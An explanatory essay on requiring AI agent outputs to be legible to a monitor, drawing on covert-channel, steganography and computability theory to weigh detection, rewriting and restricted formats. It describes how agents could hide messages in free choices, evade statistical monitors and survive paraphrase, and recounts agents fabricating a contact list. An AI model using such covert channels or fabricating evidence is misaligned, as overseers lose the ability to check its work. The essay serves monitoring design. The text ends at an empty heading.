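# Requiring every AI agent output to be legible to a monitor, and what that costs

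## What it means for an agent's output to be legible

An AI system's output is legible to the extent that whoever inspects it can make sense of it. Legibility matters most for AI agents, which are language models inside software that lets them act. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent by its loop, in which the model plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. While a chatbot mostly produces text for a person to read, an agent produces program code, images, archives, messages to other agents and sometimes other trained models. An artifact is anything an agent emits that someone or something else will use. The monitor is the person or AI model that inspects an artifact, before or after it goes into use.

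A developer who worries about what agents might slip past their overseers could forbid the use of any artifact that the monitor cannot interpret. The meaning of "interpret" would make a good deal of difference to whether anyone can enforce this rule, how much work it would reject, and how much accuracy, speed and money would be lost.

Suppose a retailer asks an agent to improve the program that forecasts its sales. The agent delivers a code change, a chart of forecasting errors saved as an image, a compressed dataset of past sales, a small trained model that makes the new forecasts, and a note to a second agent, which will install everything.

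### The reader is part of the definition

An agent's output is legible when a specified monitor, with given time and tools, can interpret it well enough to spot what that monitor is looking for. A claim that an output is legible is incomplete unless it specifies all of these. For example, a clerk who opens a compressed dataset in a text editor sees nonsense, while a colleague with the right unpacking tool sees a table of dates, shops, quantities and prices. In five minutes she can tell whether the columns make sense, but not whether someone altered forty of the prices in a million rows.

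In robotics, a plan is legible when an onlooker can tell what the robot is trying to do. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026), the designer models the observer as someone who watches the robot's actions and weighs them as evidence for each of several possible goals. Roughly, the planner looks for actions that lead the observer to assign a high probability to the true goal, P(true goal | actions seen), even if a more efficient plan exists. An observer who has more possible goals in mind may find the same actions ambiguous.

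Research on chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts, also has to specify who should be able to understand that reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish an average legibility score from 0 to 4. A language model calibrated against human ratings assigns the score, and the intended reader is a person with the user's language skills and no outside help. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish evidence on the legibility of their models' reasoning, but they define legibility differently, so their figures should not be compared directly.

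*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a different reader, a weaker model that receives the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and has to continue it. Legibility is measured by how well the weaker model succeeds. The paper also scores brevity as 1/n, where n is the number of tokens (the word fragments that models process) in the text. This score is the same for every reader, and a text in dense private shorthand would do well on it. The continuation test is closer to what a monitor needs, but a model that can finish a calculation may still fail to notice a theft.

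An agent's output may also need to be legible to someone who reviews it later. *The Khipu Problem* (2026) describes a reviewer who asks whether an AI system was right to deny a request. She may need to know which records the system had available, whether a human had to approve the decision, and whether the software changed between the draft and the final action. Even if extensive logs contain all of this, she may still have to rely on the memory of the people who ran the system. The institution responsible for the system can therefore find it illegible even when its operators can explain it.

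### Four demands under one word

Someone who asks for legible output may want any of four things, and they differ enormously in difficulty.

An output is legible in the weakest sense if it *parses*, meaning that the code compiles, the image displays, or the archive unpacks. Software can check this quickly, but the check shows almost nothing about what the file is for.

*Comprehension* requires the monitor to understand what the artifact does. This is what most people mean by legibility, and the monitor's skill and time matter most here.

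*Full accounting* requires an explanation for everything in the artifact, which is much stricter than requiring comprehension. A reader can understand a letter perfectly without knowing why the writer chose "begin" over "start". Usually there is no reason, but such a choice can carry a message between people who have agreed on what each option means. A path that carries information although it wasn't designed to is called a covert channel. Steganography is the practice of hiding information inside content that looks ordinary, as spies once did by writing in invisible ink between the lines of a family letter. A monitor could understand every visible sentence of such a letter and still miss the hidden message.

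*Verification* requires only that the monitor can confirm a stated property of the output, such as that the code passes its tests or that the dataset has as many rows as the retailer's ledger. The monitor need not understand anything else about the file.

An artifact can pass the first three and fail the last. Reid and colleagues recount a case from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that came across the file then took its existence as proof that the list was real, and four agents spent four days searching for the contents while people repeatedly told them there were none. Anyone could open and understand the file, and it had no contents to account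 for, but nobody had verified the claim in its name.

How legible the retailer's delivery is depends on the monitor. Suppose the monitor is an experienced programmer with ordinary tools and an hour to spend.

| Item as delivered | Parsing | Comprehension | Full accounting | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code change | Yes | Yes, if it is short and plainly written | No: names, comments and layout are free choices | In part: tests cover the cases they try |
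| Chart | Yes | Yes | No: the eye misses small differences in colour | No: checking the bars requires the data |
| Compressed dataset | Yes, after unpacking | In outline: the columns, but not every row | No: row order and stray digits have no stated reason | In part: totals against the retailer's ledger |
| Trained model | Yes, it loads | No: it is a long list of numbers | No | In part: accuracy on sales figures kept back for testing |
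| Note to the other agent | Yes | Yes, if it uses ordinary words | No: many wordings would serve | In part: its claims about the other files |

Every item parses, but none can be fully explained. This can happen even when the agent has done nothing wrong, because any format that leaves its author a choice leaves something to explain. The trained model differs from the other items because the programmer can't read it at all but can still measure how well it forecasts.

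### Explainable, checkable, monitorable

Three related terms are easily confused with *legible*. The first is *explainable*, which means that someone can give an account of how the output was produced. That account is separate from the output and may be false. Reid and colleagues suggest requiring agents that work in an unreadable format to attach a human-readable justification, but they concede that it may not match the agent's actual reasoning.

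An artifact is *checkable* if a monitor can verify it, whether or not the monitor understands it. For example, a technician can confirm that a file is identical to an approved copy without opening it. Approval is different because it may involve neither checking nor understanding. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a paper on how people delegate work to agents, illustrates this with the "human in the loop", the person whose consent an agent needs before it proceeds. If that person only ever has to approve or reject, someone who understands nothing about the output can do the job. The paper adds that a one-word approval can be sound when the reasoning is on record and the approver has read it.

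*Monitorable* describes the agent's behaviour, and an artifact is only one source of evidence about that behaviour. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which an overseer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. The evidence may come from the actions, from activations (the numbers inside the model as it runs) or from the chain of thought. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability more broadly, as how far one can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence.

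So an agent can be monitorable even when its artifacts are opaque. If the retailer's agent writes in its chain of thought that it will store customer records inside the forecasting model, the monitor can raise the alarm without reading the model. Otherwise, the monitor has to inspect the model file.

### Four ways to enforce the rule

A deployer who wants to hold agents to legible output can do four things with an artifact that falls short.

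The bluntest response to an illegible output is to refuse it. If a retailer's monitor can't read a trained forecasting model, it blocks the model, and the retailer keeps its old forecasts. If the model was harmless, the refusal is a false positive, meaning the monitor flagged or rejected a legitimate artifact. Ordinary software work involves many files that look unreadable for innocent reasons, so a strict refusal rule can block a lot of legitimate work.

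The monitor can instead rewrite the artifact. A trusted model rewords the note, keeping its meaning, before the second agent sees it, and a program re-saves the chart. The monitor doesn't have to find a hidden message, because rewriting disturbs the details that might carry one. Reid and colleagues include paraphrasing between agents among their controls and say that it can block many but not all steganographic signals. Rewriting can also damage the contents. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* distinguishes its use of "legible" from James Scott's older one, in which a state simplifies what it governs so that it can count it, and destroys local knowledge in the process. Forcing every output into a standard form risks the same loss.

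A third option is to require the agent to provide the source of its output, such as the plotting script and numbers behind a chart, or the training code and data behind a model. The source is usually far easier to read than the output. But a monitor can't tell from a readable script alone whether the agent used it to make the chart.

The monitor can close that gap by rebuilding the output. It reads the source, discards the delivered file and produces a new one from the source on a machine it controls. This takes seconds for the chart, but the model has to be trained a second time, and the monitor must still be able to understand the source.

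### Who asks for legibility

Scientists, officials and company researchers met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research, and the consensus they published included ten principles for managing agents. Under one of these, legibility, deployers, operators, users and affected outsiders should be able to follow an agent's planning, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning. Another principle, auditability, concerns whether a reviewer can reconstruct what an agent did, whereas legibility concerns whether the reviewer can understand it. On this view, developers should build displays that make the agent's reasoning comprehensible, because a bare list of actions in an opaque log is not enough.

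Reid and colleagues warn of "legibility collapse", in which agents that interact over time drift from ordinary language towards compressed or specialised formats that people cannot interpret without dedicated tools. This can happen without anyone intending it, because agents repeat shorthand that happens to work, and no authority on the open internet is responsible for keeping their messages readable. The drift can be gradual, and audits and investigations can stop working without any visible failure. Agents that gain from evading oversight might also hide their messages deliberately, which is a separate danger that calls for different controls.

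Reid and colleagues acknowledge that agents may plan and coordinate more efficiently in formats that humans cannot read. The legibility tax is the performance lost because an output must be legible or checkable.

Both documents are mainly about reasoning and messages. A company could fully satisfy the Singapore principle and still install a forecasting model that nobody can read. Reid and colleagues come closer to a rule for all artifacts in their advice on agents that collude in secret. They say that if agents can produce text, images, code and files, monitoring must cover all of them. Elsewhere, they leave open whether every action and its reasoning must remain legible, or whether better interpretability tools or separate readable records could compensate where they aren't.

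### Why the monitor is usually a model

Suppose the retailer runs fifty agents and each makes ten deliveries a day. If each delivery takes twenty minutes to inspect, that is about 167 hours of reading every day, or full-time work for 21 people. Most of them would soon read badly. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers under such a load come to trust automated output too readily, approve requests by reflex and eventually lose the skills needed to catch a mistake. They recommend that organisations set a maximum load per reviewer and slow the agents down when the queue exceeds it, which few businesses will want to do.

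The monitor that reads an agent's output is typically another frontier agent, used alongside traditional security monitoring, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitor may review the agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) calls AI monitors the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally. When OpenAI used GPT-5.4 as its monitor, the model covered 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic, and the more serious cases went to people within 30 minutes.

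Whether an output is legible depends on the monitor. A model can read a thousand lines of dense, uncommented code much faster than a programmer can, so it may easily follow files that a programmer couldn't understand in an hour. But it may also miss the same problems the agent misses, particularly if the same company built both. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two of them were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

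## Theory: how much information readable output can still hide

Even a monitor that understands every sentence of an output can miss a message hidden in free choices, such as writing "begin" instead of "start". Computer scientists studied this problem for decades before anyone deployed AI agents, because they wanted to use programs and messengers they didn't trust with secrets.

### A bill and a prison

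Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program, the service, on private data. The customer can see wrong answers if the service does the job badly, but will generally see no sign that it has passed the data to the service's owner. Lampson called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, and listed ways a service might leak data. It could write the data into a file that its owner can open, or send its owner a message. It could also signal the data by varying how heavily it used the computer, which another program could detect from the machine's speed.

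The leak most like an agent's output is the one through the bill. The owner has to receive a bill, and the customer can read all of it, but the amounts may encode something about the customer's data. Lampson estimated that suitably restricting the bill's format would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An agent's deliveries are also meant to go out, anyone can read them, and the agent partly controls their form.

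Lampson proposed eliminating the leak with a rule called masking, under which the customer determines everything the service puts into its outgoing channels. The customer would work out the bill from published prices, as a company does when it sends a purchase order, and the service could only accept or refuse the job. Lampson conceded that enforcing this rule on every channel might take a lot of resources. A customer willing to accept some leakage could use fewer resources by limiting how much gets out.

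Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed a related problem in 1983. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, and the warden will carry their messages only if he can read them. The problem came from work on a nuclear test ban treaty. Under the treaty, a country might host another country's monitoring equipment and want to be sure that the equipment sent home only the agreed readings. The host could decode and check each transmission.

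Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explained why this check can fail. Suppose two coded forms decode to the same reading. The host decodes whichever one arrives, finds the expected reading and concludes that the message hides nothing, "which, technically speaking, is true". A receiver who knows about both forms also learns one bit from which one arrived. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. In two digital signature schemes of the time, each message had so many valid signatures that the choice among them could carry as much information as the message itself.

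### The Orange Book's limits

Lampson's less demanding alternative became US policy when the US Department of Defense (1985) adopted the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, a standard for computers that handle classified information, known as the Orange Book. Its guideline on covert channels allows a system to have some and grades them by how fast they could leak information.

| Maximum rate of the channel | Treatment under the guideline | Most it could leak in a day |
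|---|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | High: the system should not have such channels | More than 1 megabyte |
| 1 to 100 bits per second | Tolerable where removal would slow the system too much; audit where possible | 11 kilobytes to 1 megabyte |
| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings; audit where possible | 1 to 11 kilobytes |
| Under 0.1 bits per second | Acceptable in most settings | About 1 kilobyte |

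The upper limit was based on the speed of computer terminals, many of which ran at about 100 bits per second. The Department of Defense thought it inappropriate to call a system secure if it could leak secrets as fast as it produced ordinary output. The limit of one bit per second was based on performance. Slow channels were often built deep into a system's design, and slowing them further tended to slow the system for legitimate users too. Auditing the faster channels need not affect performance, and it gives administrators a chance to notice and deal with a serious leak.

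Manufacturers seeking the higher security ratings had to find their systems' covert channels and determine the maximum rate of each. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) explains how to do both. If N(t) is the number of different transmissions that a channel allows in time t, its capacity is the limit of log₂N(t)/t as t grows. The formula gave 47.6 and 0.51 bits per second for two channels in Secure Xenix, a high-security operating system. Only the slower channel was within the range that the Orange Book called acceptable in most settings.

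The penalty for closing a channel varied widely. Gligor warned that permanently dividing a computer's memory between security levels could leave parts of it idle and slow the machine significantly. Another channel, which could carry up to 500 bits per second, existed because systems numbered their running programs consecutively. Numbering them at random could make the leak negligible with almost no penalty. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner's 1975 reply to Lampson argued that channels like the bill could be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing those that work through the machine's speed seemed to carry a "direct and unreasonable performance penalty". For AI agents, the bill-like channels may well be harder to close, because a customer can calculate a bill in advance but nobody can do that for a useful new program.

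American security standards still allow some covert channels. Under the government's current catalogue of controls, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *SC-31(2) Maximum Bandwidth*, an organisation reduces its covert channels to rates it sets for itself, because eliminating them completely usually affects performance significantly. Even covert channel analysis is optional for most systems, as csf.tools' *SC-31* lists it in none of the catalogue's low, moderate or high security baselines.

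### Counting the choices

If N outputs would serve equally well, the choice among them can carry at most log₂N bits, a limit called its capacity. Two such outputs allow one bit, 1,024 allow ten, and a single output allows none.

Suppose the retailer's forecasting program begins with ten independent statements that set options such as the currency and the time zone. The agent can put them in 10! = 3,628,800 orders without changing how the program behaves, so the order alone can carry log₂(3,628,800) ≈ 21.8 bits. That would be enough to single out one customer from a list of 3.6 million, and a programmer who understood every statement would see nothing unusual.

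The capacity grows quickly with the length of the list, and a hundred such statements would allow about 525 bits. Dependencies between the statements reduce the capacity. If five of the ten had to come before the other five, only 5! × 5! = 14,400 orders would work, allowing 13.8 bits. The bits from separate choices add up, so if the agent could also give each of ten variables any one of four equally good names, that would allow another 20 bits.

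Requiring the statements to be in alphabetical order removes all 21.8 bits, because it leaves one permitted order and log₂1 is zero. Such a rule creates a canonical form, a single agreed way to write any given content. The monitor could reject any program whose statements are out of order, or simply sort them itself.

A canonical form only removes the choices it covers. If the rule only sorts the statements, an agent can still choose the variable names or add a statement that has no effect. To remove every choice that doesn't affect the content, the rule would have to turn all outputs with the same content into the same text. That is easy for a list of settings but much harder for programs in general.

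The figure of log₂N is a ceiling, which a sender reaches only by using all the options equally often. People rarely do that. Suppose that agents writing notes ordinarily choose "begin" nine times in ten and "start" once. A sender who keeps to these proportions can convey, on average, no more than the entropy of the choice:

H = −(0.9 log₂0.9 + 0.1 log₂0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

A sender who used the two words equally often could convey a full bit each time, but "start" would then appear five times as often as usual, which a monitor might notice.

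### What a search for oddities can find

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the monitor's job as a statistical test between two explanations. Either an output came from the ordinary distribution, P_C, or it came from the distribution of outputs that carry a hidden message, P_S. Cachin measured the security of the hiding scheme by the relative entropy between them:

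D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂[P_C(x) / P_S(x)]

The sum runs over all possible outputs x. D is zero when the two distributions are identical, in which case the scheme is perfectly secure and the monitor can do no better than guessing. For the sender who uses "begin" and "start" equally often, D is 0.53 bits per choice. A monitor that never flags an innocent agent will miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^−D, so when D is small, such a monitor misses most hidden messages. Cachin showed that secure schemes exist if the ordinary distribution meets certain conditions.

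A monitor that keeps records is more likely to catch an imperfect sender, because relative entropy adds up over independent outputs. At 0.01 bits per output, the minimum chance of a miss is 99 percent after one output, 50 percent after a hundred, and 0.1 percent after a thousand. This accumulation underlies the square-root law of Ker, Filler and Fridrich, which *A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011) describes as a limit on hidden capacity under a watchful monitor. The evidence from each choice grows roughly with the square of the fraction of choices the sender uses to hide information. To keep the total evidence constant as a text gets longer, the sender has to use a smaller fraction of it, so a text a hundred times as long can safely hide only about ten times as much. The law doesn't restrict a sender who reproduces the ordinary distribution exactly.

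Real monitors also have limited computing power. In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, gave a definition that takes this into account. The monitor may examine as many samples of ordinary output as it has time for. It then receives outputs that are either all ordinary or all carry hidden messages, which the monitor itself has chosen, and has to say which. Its advantage is the difference between two probabilities:

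|P(it reports hiding, when there is hiding) − P(it reports hiding, when there is none)|

A scheme is secure if this advantage is negligible for every monitor that runs in a feasible time. Hopper and colleagues proved that secure schemes exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and underlie most of modern cryptography. The ordinary output must also be varied enough that, roughly, every possible next piece always has a probability below one half. Prose easily meets this condition if the pieces are sentences, but a form with one permitted answer in each box does not.

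A monitor that looks only for unusual statistics can therefore catch agents that hide information carelessly. It can't detect a scheme that is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense, even with unlimited computing power. If a scheme meets the definition of Hopper and colleagues, a statistical difference may exist, but no practical computation will find it. Output that looks normal to such a monitor may still contain a hidden message.

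These proofs also assume a capable sender. Hopper and colleagues assumed that the sender can draw ordinary outputs at will, each independent of the last, and can return to the same point to draw again. They cautioned that a person may be unable to do this and that a real warden would take advantage. A language model comes closer because software can run it repeatedly from the same starting text, although an agent in the middle of a task may not have that kind of access to itself. *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography* (Dedić, Itkis and colleagues, 2008) proved that even with such access, a sender that knows only the channel's entropy and how to sample from it needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the amount hidden per output.

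A more basic difficulty is that both definitions compare an output with ordinary output, so someone has to know what ordinary output is. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue that this is circular for the reasoning of language models, because a researcher collecting a sample of innocent reasoning would already need a way to tell which reasoning was innocent. Wording isn't a reliable guide, since training can produce odd but harmless wording and text with hidden content can look entirely normal. A sample from one model also may not suit another, because normal reasoning varies widely with the model and its training. Anwar and colleagues instead propose comparing how useful a text is to its intended reader with how useful it is to a trusted reader who doesn't know the code. They call the difference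 the steganographic gap.

### Changing everything that passes

A monitor that can't detect hidden information can still rewrite the output. Researchers often call the monitor a warden, after the one in Simmons's prison example. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) defines passive wardens as those that analyse traffic without influencing it. An active warden alters everything that passes, whether or not it looks suspicious.

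Postal censors tried to remove hidden messages by hand during the Second World War. According to Hopper and colleagues, many deleted innocent-looking sentences or whole paragraphs at random in case they carried a message. American censors also reworded telegrams. One changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?" The new wording kept the meaning but apparently lost something the recipient needed.

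How much a warden can change depends on what legitimate users need. Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, used the term "minimal requisite fidelity" for a level of detail that is acceptable to users but destroys covert communication. An artifact's requisite fidelity is how much of it must survive rewriting for it to still serve its purpose, and the warden can change the rest.

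Fisk and colleagues applied the idea to internet traffic, where published standards define what each part of a packet means. A warden that knows the standard can reset the parts that make no difference to the recipient. They built software that hid data in those parts and a warden that stopped it. Images have no comparable standard, so a warden has to add noise, but only as much as people will accept, which may leave some hidden detail intact. Adding noise isn't an option for a packet or a program, because one wrong digit can break it.

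For structured formats like packets, Fisk and colleagues claimed they could completely eliminate "certain" covert channels with high assurance. On its web page at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the team promised to eliminate "any" covert channel. The paper's claim is safer, because a warden can remove only freedom that somebody has identified as unnecessary.

The retailer's delivery contains both kinds of material. The monitor can unpack the dataset, sort its rows by date and shop, and compress it again with its own software, since nobody needs the original row order. It must keep the prices exactly as they are. There is no standard for which words matter in the note to the second agent, so whoever rewrites it has to use judgement. Perhaps nobody knows which digits in the trained model are necessary.

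Rewriting a message leaves some capacity for hidden information if the new wording still depends on the original. Suppose a sender uses two words equally often and a rewriter swaps them with probability p. The remaining capacity per choice is 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) is the entropy of a choice with probabilities p and 1 − p. If the rewriter swaps the words 10 percent of the time, 0.53 bits remain. At 40 percent, 0.03 bits remain, so a long report with a thousand such choices could still carry about 29 bits. The capacity reaches zero only at 50 percent, when the output word no longer depends on the original. Lampson had already noted that a suitable code can send information reliably through a noisy channel however small the sender's effect on it, as long as that effect isn't zero. Experiments are needed to measure how much capacity survives a real paraphrase.

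Senders who share no secret key are more vulnerable. Li and Craver found that the number of errors a warden needs to disrupt their communication grows no faster than the square root of the text's length, so spreading a message across a longer text makes it more fragile. This could hinder agents that have to agree on a code while the warden watches, but it is less reassuring about agents that already share a secret.

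### Whether zero capacity is worth its price

Hopper and colleagues noted that a warden with unlimited power could replace every message with a fresh sample of ordinary output, which would destroy any hidden information along with what the sender openly wanted to say. They therefore studied wardens that may make only limited changes, such as altering at most one percent of the bits, and proved that hidden messages can survive a broad class of these wardens. They described their most general scheme as impractical, but it shows that a limit on rewriting can protect both the visible message and a hidden one.

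This suggests an argument against aiming for zero capacity. To reach zero, the monitor has to fix every feature of the output that a reader could observe, as masking requires. Masking works for a bill because the customer can calculate it. If the retailer could calculate the whole delivery in the same way, it wouldn't need the agent. The agent is useful largely because it makes choices nobody has already made, such as how to structure a program or what to tell a colleague, and each choice could carry hidden information. On this argument, removing all capacity would also remove all the agent's freedom of expression and most of its usefulness.

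That argument goes too far for tasks with one correct answer. If the agent has to list the prime factors of a large number from smallest to largest, only one list is correct, and the monitor can check it quickly even if finding it took enormous effort. The agent can deviate only by answering late, wrongly or not at all. The argument is much stronger for forecasting programs, notes and designs, which have many acceptable answers.

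For those, a low capacity may be enough, depending on what the agent could leak. Suppose canonical forms and rewriting cut the retailer's leak to one bit per delivery. Its fifty agents, with ten deliveries a day each, could together leak 500 bits a day. At that rate, a 100-megabyte file of customer records would take about 4,400 years to leak, but a 128-bit encryption key would take about six hours. At the Orange Book's limit of one bit per second, the key would take about two minutes and the file 25 years. A deployer who relies on low capacity therefore has to keep small, valuable secrets away from the agents.

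The combined rate of all covert channels also matters more than the rate of any one. Gligor pointed out that the rates of channels running in parallel add up, although the Orange Book neither required nor recommended that manufacturers consider them together. A retailer with fifty agents, each producing several kinds of artifact, would have to consider all their channels together.

Keeping a hidden channel's capacity low does little to stop agents from signalling to each other. The Department of Defense was worried about leaks of classified data, which usually do more damage as more data gets out. But an agent might need only one bit to signal another to approve a flawed code change, and any limit above zero would eventually let that bit through. The retailer would do better to take the decision away from the second agent, for example by installing a change only if it passes tests that neither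 agent can alter.

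## Theory: limits on reading code, compressed data and model weights

A note in plain English mostly means what it appears to mean, though its wording may also carry other information. Other artifacts are harder to interpret. To judge a program, for example, a monitor has to work out what it will do when it runs, possibly on inputs that nobody has tried. Mathematicians and cryptographers have proved several limits on what a monitor can learn from such artifacts. Most of these proofs apply to a monitor that must judge whatever an agent gives it, a situation that a deployer can often avoid.

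### Predicting what a program will do

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can correctly answer a non-trivial question about program behaviour for every program. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. One example is whether a program ever copies customer records to an outside address. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "customer", which a simple search can answer.

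The proof builds on the halting problem, the task of telling, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can do this. Suppose the retailer's monitor could always tell whether a program leaks records. Someone could then take any program M and write a second program that runs M privately and leaks the records if and only if M stops. Checking the second program for leaks would then reveal whether M stops, for any M, which Turing had proved impossible.

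*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies this reasoning to a gatekeeper that decides from the code alone whether an AI assistant's program may run. One example is a program that searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved. A programmer can therefore understand every line of this short program and still be unable to say whether it is safe.

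A monitor that watches a program run can confirm a violation when it happens, but watching can never confirm that no violation will come later. A rule that a program's published output must not depend on a secret is even harder to check. Pérez-Acle proves that no procedure can confirm every compliant program, and none can confirm every violation, because output that has stopped looks the same as output that is merely slow. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) likewise concludes that passing security tests cannot establish that no exploit exists, and that only a proof can. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows that no guardrail algorithm placed between an agent and the computer it uses can block every dangerous program without also blocking safe ones, and that any finite blacklist lets some dangerous programs through.

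Real programs run under time limits, which makes the question answerable. To find out whether a program misbehaves within an hour, the monitor can run it for an hour in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker that is always right cannot be much faster than this in the worst case. A program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicted, so any verdict on it that arrives before the hour is up will be wrong. Reading code is faster than running it only if the monitor is sometimes allowed to give no verdict.

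Such programs hardly ever turn up by accident. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. Watching for eight steps missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe ones among the longest programs, but watching for 128 steps missed none. When each checker faced a program written to defeat it, the seven that took shortcuts failed every time, and only the one that ran the program for the full period was always right. Random programs are a poor model of what an agent writes for a retailer, so the percentages should not be applied to agents. But an agent with something to hide would be trying to defeat its checker, as the programs in the second test were written to do.

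Such an agent might also obfuscate its code, rewriting it so that it behaves the same but is hard to read. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that perfect obfuscation is impossible in general, because some programs always reveal more to someone who has the code than to someone who can only run it. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve a weaker kind, under assumptions that cryptographers considered well founded. It ensures that if two programs of the same size do exactly the same thing, nobody with feasible computing power can tell their obfuscated versions apart. That is enough to hide secrets inside working code, although the construction was far too slow for ordinary software. Obfuscation does not make code look ordinary, so a monitor can reject tangled code without deciphering it.

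### Accepting only what the monitor can decide

Rice's theorem does not stop a monitor that is free to refuse. Pérez-Acle describes what such a monitor needs. Let P be the set of all safe programs and O the set of programs that the monitor is obliged to accept. The monitor needs a third set, A, whose membership it can always decide, with

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

Everything in A is safe, and A contains everything the deployer needs. The monitor refuses programs that are in P but outside A, even though they are harmless.

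The retailer could require the agent to write its forecasting code in a small language that can only read the sales table, do arithmetic, repeat a step a fixed number of times and write one table of forecasts. Every program in this language stops, and none can contact an outside address, because the language has no instruction for it. The monitor only has to check that the program is in the language. But if a better forecast requires downloading weather data, the agent can't write that program until a person adds an instruction for it. Linux already restricts the small programs that users load into its core in a similar way, and rejects any that its verifier can't prove safe.

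For a general-purpose language, any monitor that never accepts an unsafe program must refuse infinitely many safe ones. Pérez-Acle constructs one of these safe programs, about as long as the monitor's own rules. It searches for evidence that the monitor would approve it, and misbehaves if it finds any. A reliable monitor never approves it, so it never misbehaves. This program has no practical use. How many useful programs the monitor also refuses depends on the property being checked and on how crude the check is.

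Pérez-Acle measured how often checks reject acceptable systems, using complete sets of tiny model systems. The crudest safety check accepts a system only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it. It accepted 71.9 percent of the safe systems with three states and 47.3 percent of those with five. The equivalent check for secrecy, which accepts only systems that publish nothing, accepted 35.3 percent of the systems that keep the secret with three states and 10.9 percent with five. More careful methods did better on all 483,641 programs of up to four instructions. Excluding programs whose true status was unknown, they certified 98.2 percent for safety but only 42.6 percent for secrecy, and made no errors. Secrecy was much harder to certify than safety in both tests, which is a problem for a rule that is largely about hidden information.

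Whether a monitor can check a requirement also depends on how it is worded. A monitor can confirm from a finite record that a program "writes a signed entry in the log before it changes any file", but not that it "never changes a file without good reason". Pérez-Acle recommends that rules, where possible, describe something the program visibly does.

### Compressed files look like encrypted ones

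A compressor shortens a file by removing what is predictable. If a table repeats a shop's name ten thousand times, the compressed version can store the name once and refer back to it. Good compression leaves few patterns, since any that remained could be used to shrink the file further, and good encryption also leaves few because they would help an outsider guess the contents. Compressed and encrypted data therefore look much the same to a monitor that checks only byte statistics. If it refuses everything that looks random, it will also refuse ordinary archives, photographs and videos.

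The monitor should therefore unpack the file and inspect the contents. Statistics are more informative after unpacking, because random data hardly ever compresses. There are 2ⁿ possible files of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ files that are at least k bits shorter. So with any compressor, fewer than one file in 2ᵏ⁻¹ can shrink by k bits or more. For k = 11, that is fewer than one in a thousand. A sales table that shrinks to a tenth of its size is full of regularities, as expected. If one column does not shrink at all, the monitor should check what it is for.

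A monitor may have a good way to handle data it can't check by reading. Suppose a table has a million rows, each with a random 128-bit identifier. Nobody can account for those 16 megabytes by reading them. If the identifiers come from the retailer's ledger, the monitor can compare them with the ledger. If the agent made them up, the monitor can replace them with the numbers from one to a million, as long as it makes the same replacements everywhere else the identifiers appear.

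After inspecting the contents, the monitor should recompress them itself, because most formats can pack the same contents in many ways and have room for labels and comments the recipient never looks at. Recompressing removes these choices, much as a canonical form does for text.

Sometimes the monitor cannot unpack a file because the file is damaged, encrypted or in an unsupported format. The monitor often cannot tell which, but in each case it can hold the file back and ask the agent for the same contents in a supported format. This is usually easy for an agent that already had the contents. The monitor should do the same if unpacking leaves extra bytes or exceeds a set limit on time, size or the number of nested archives. Where the business needs encryption, for example to send customer records to an accountant, the agent can hand over the readable records, and a separate service can encrypt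 them after inspection with a key that the agent never has.

### When two programs read the same file differently

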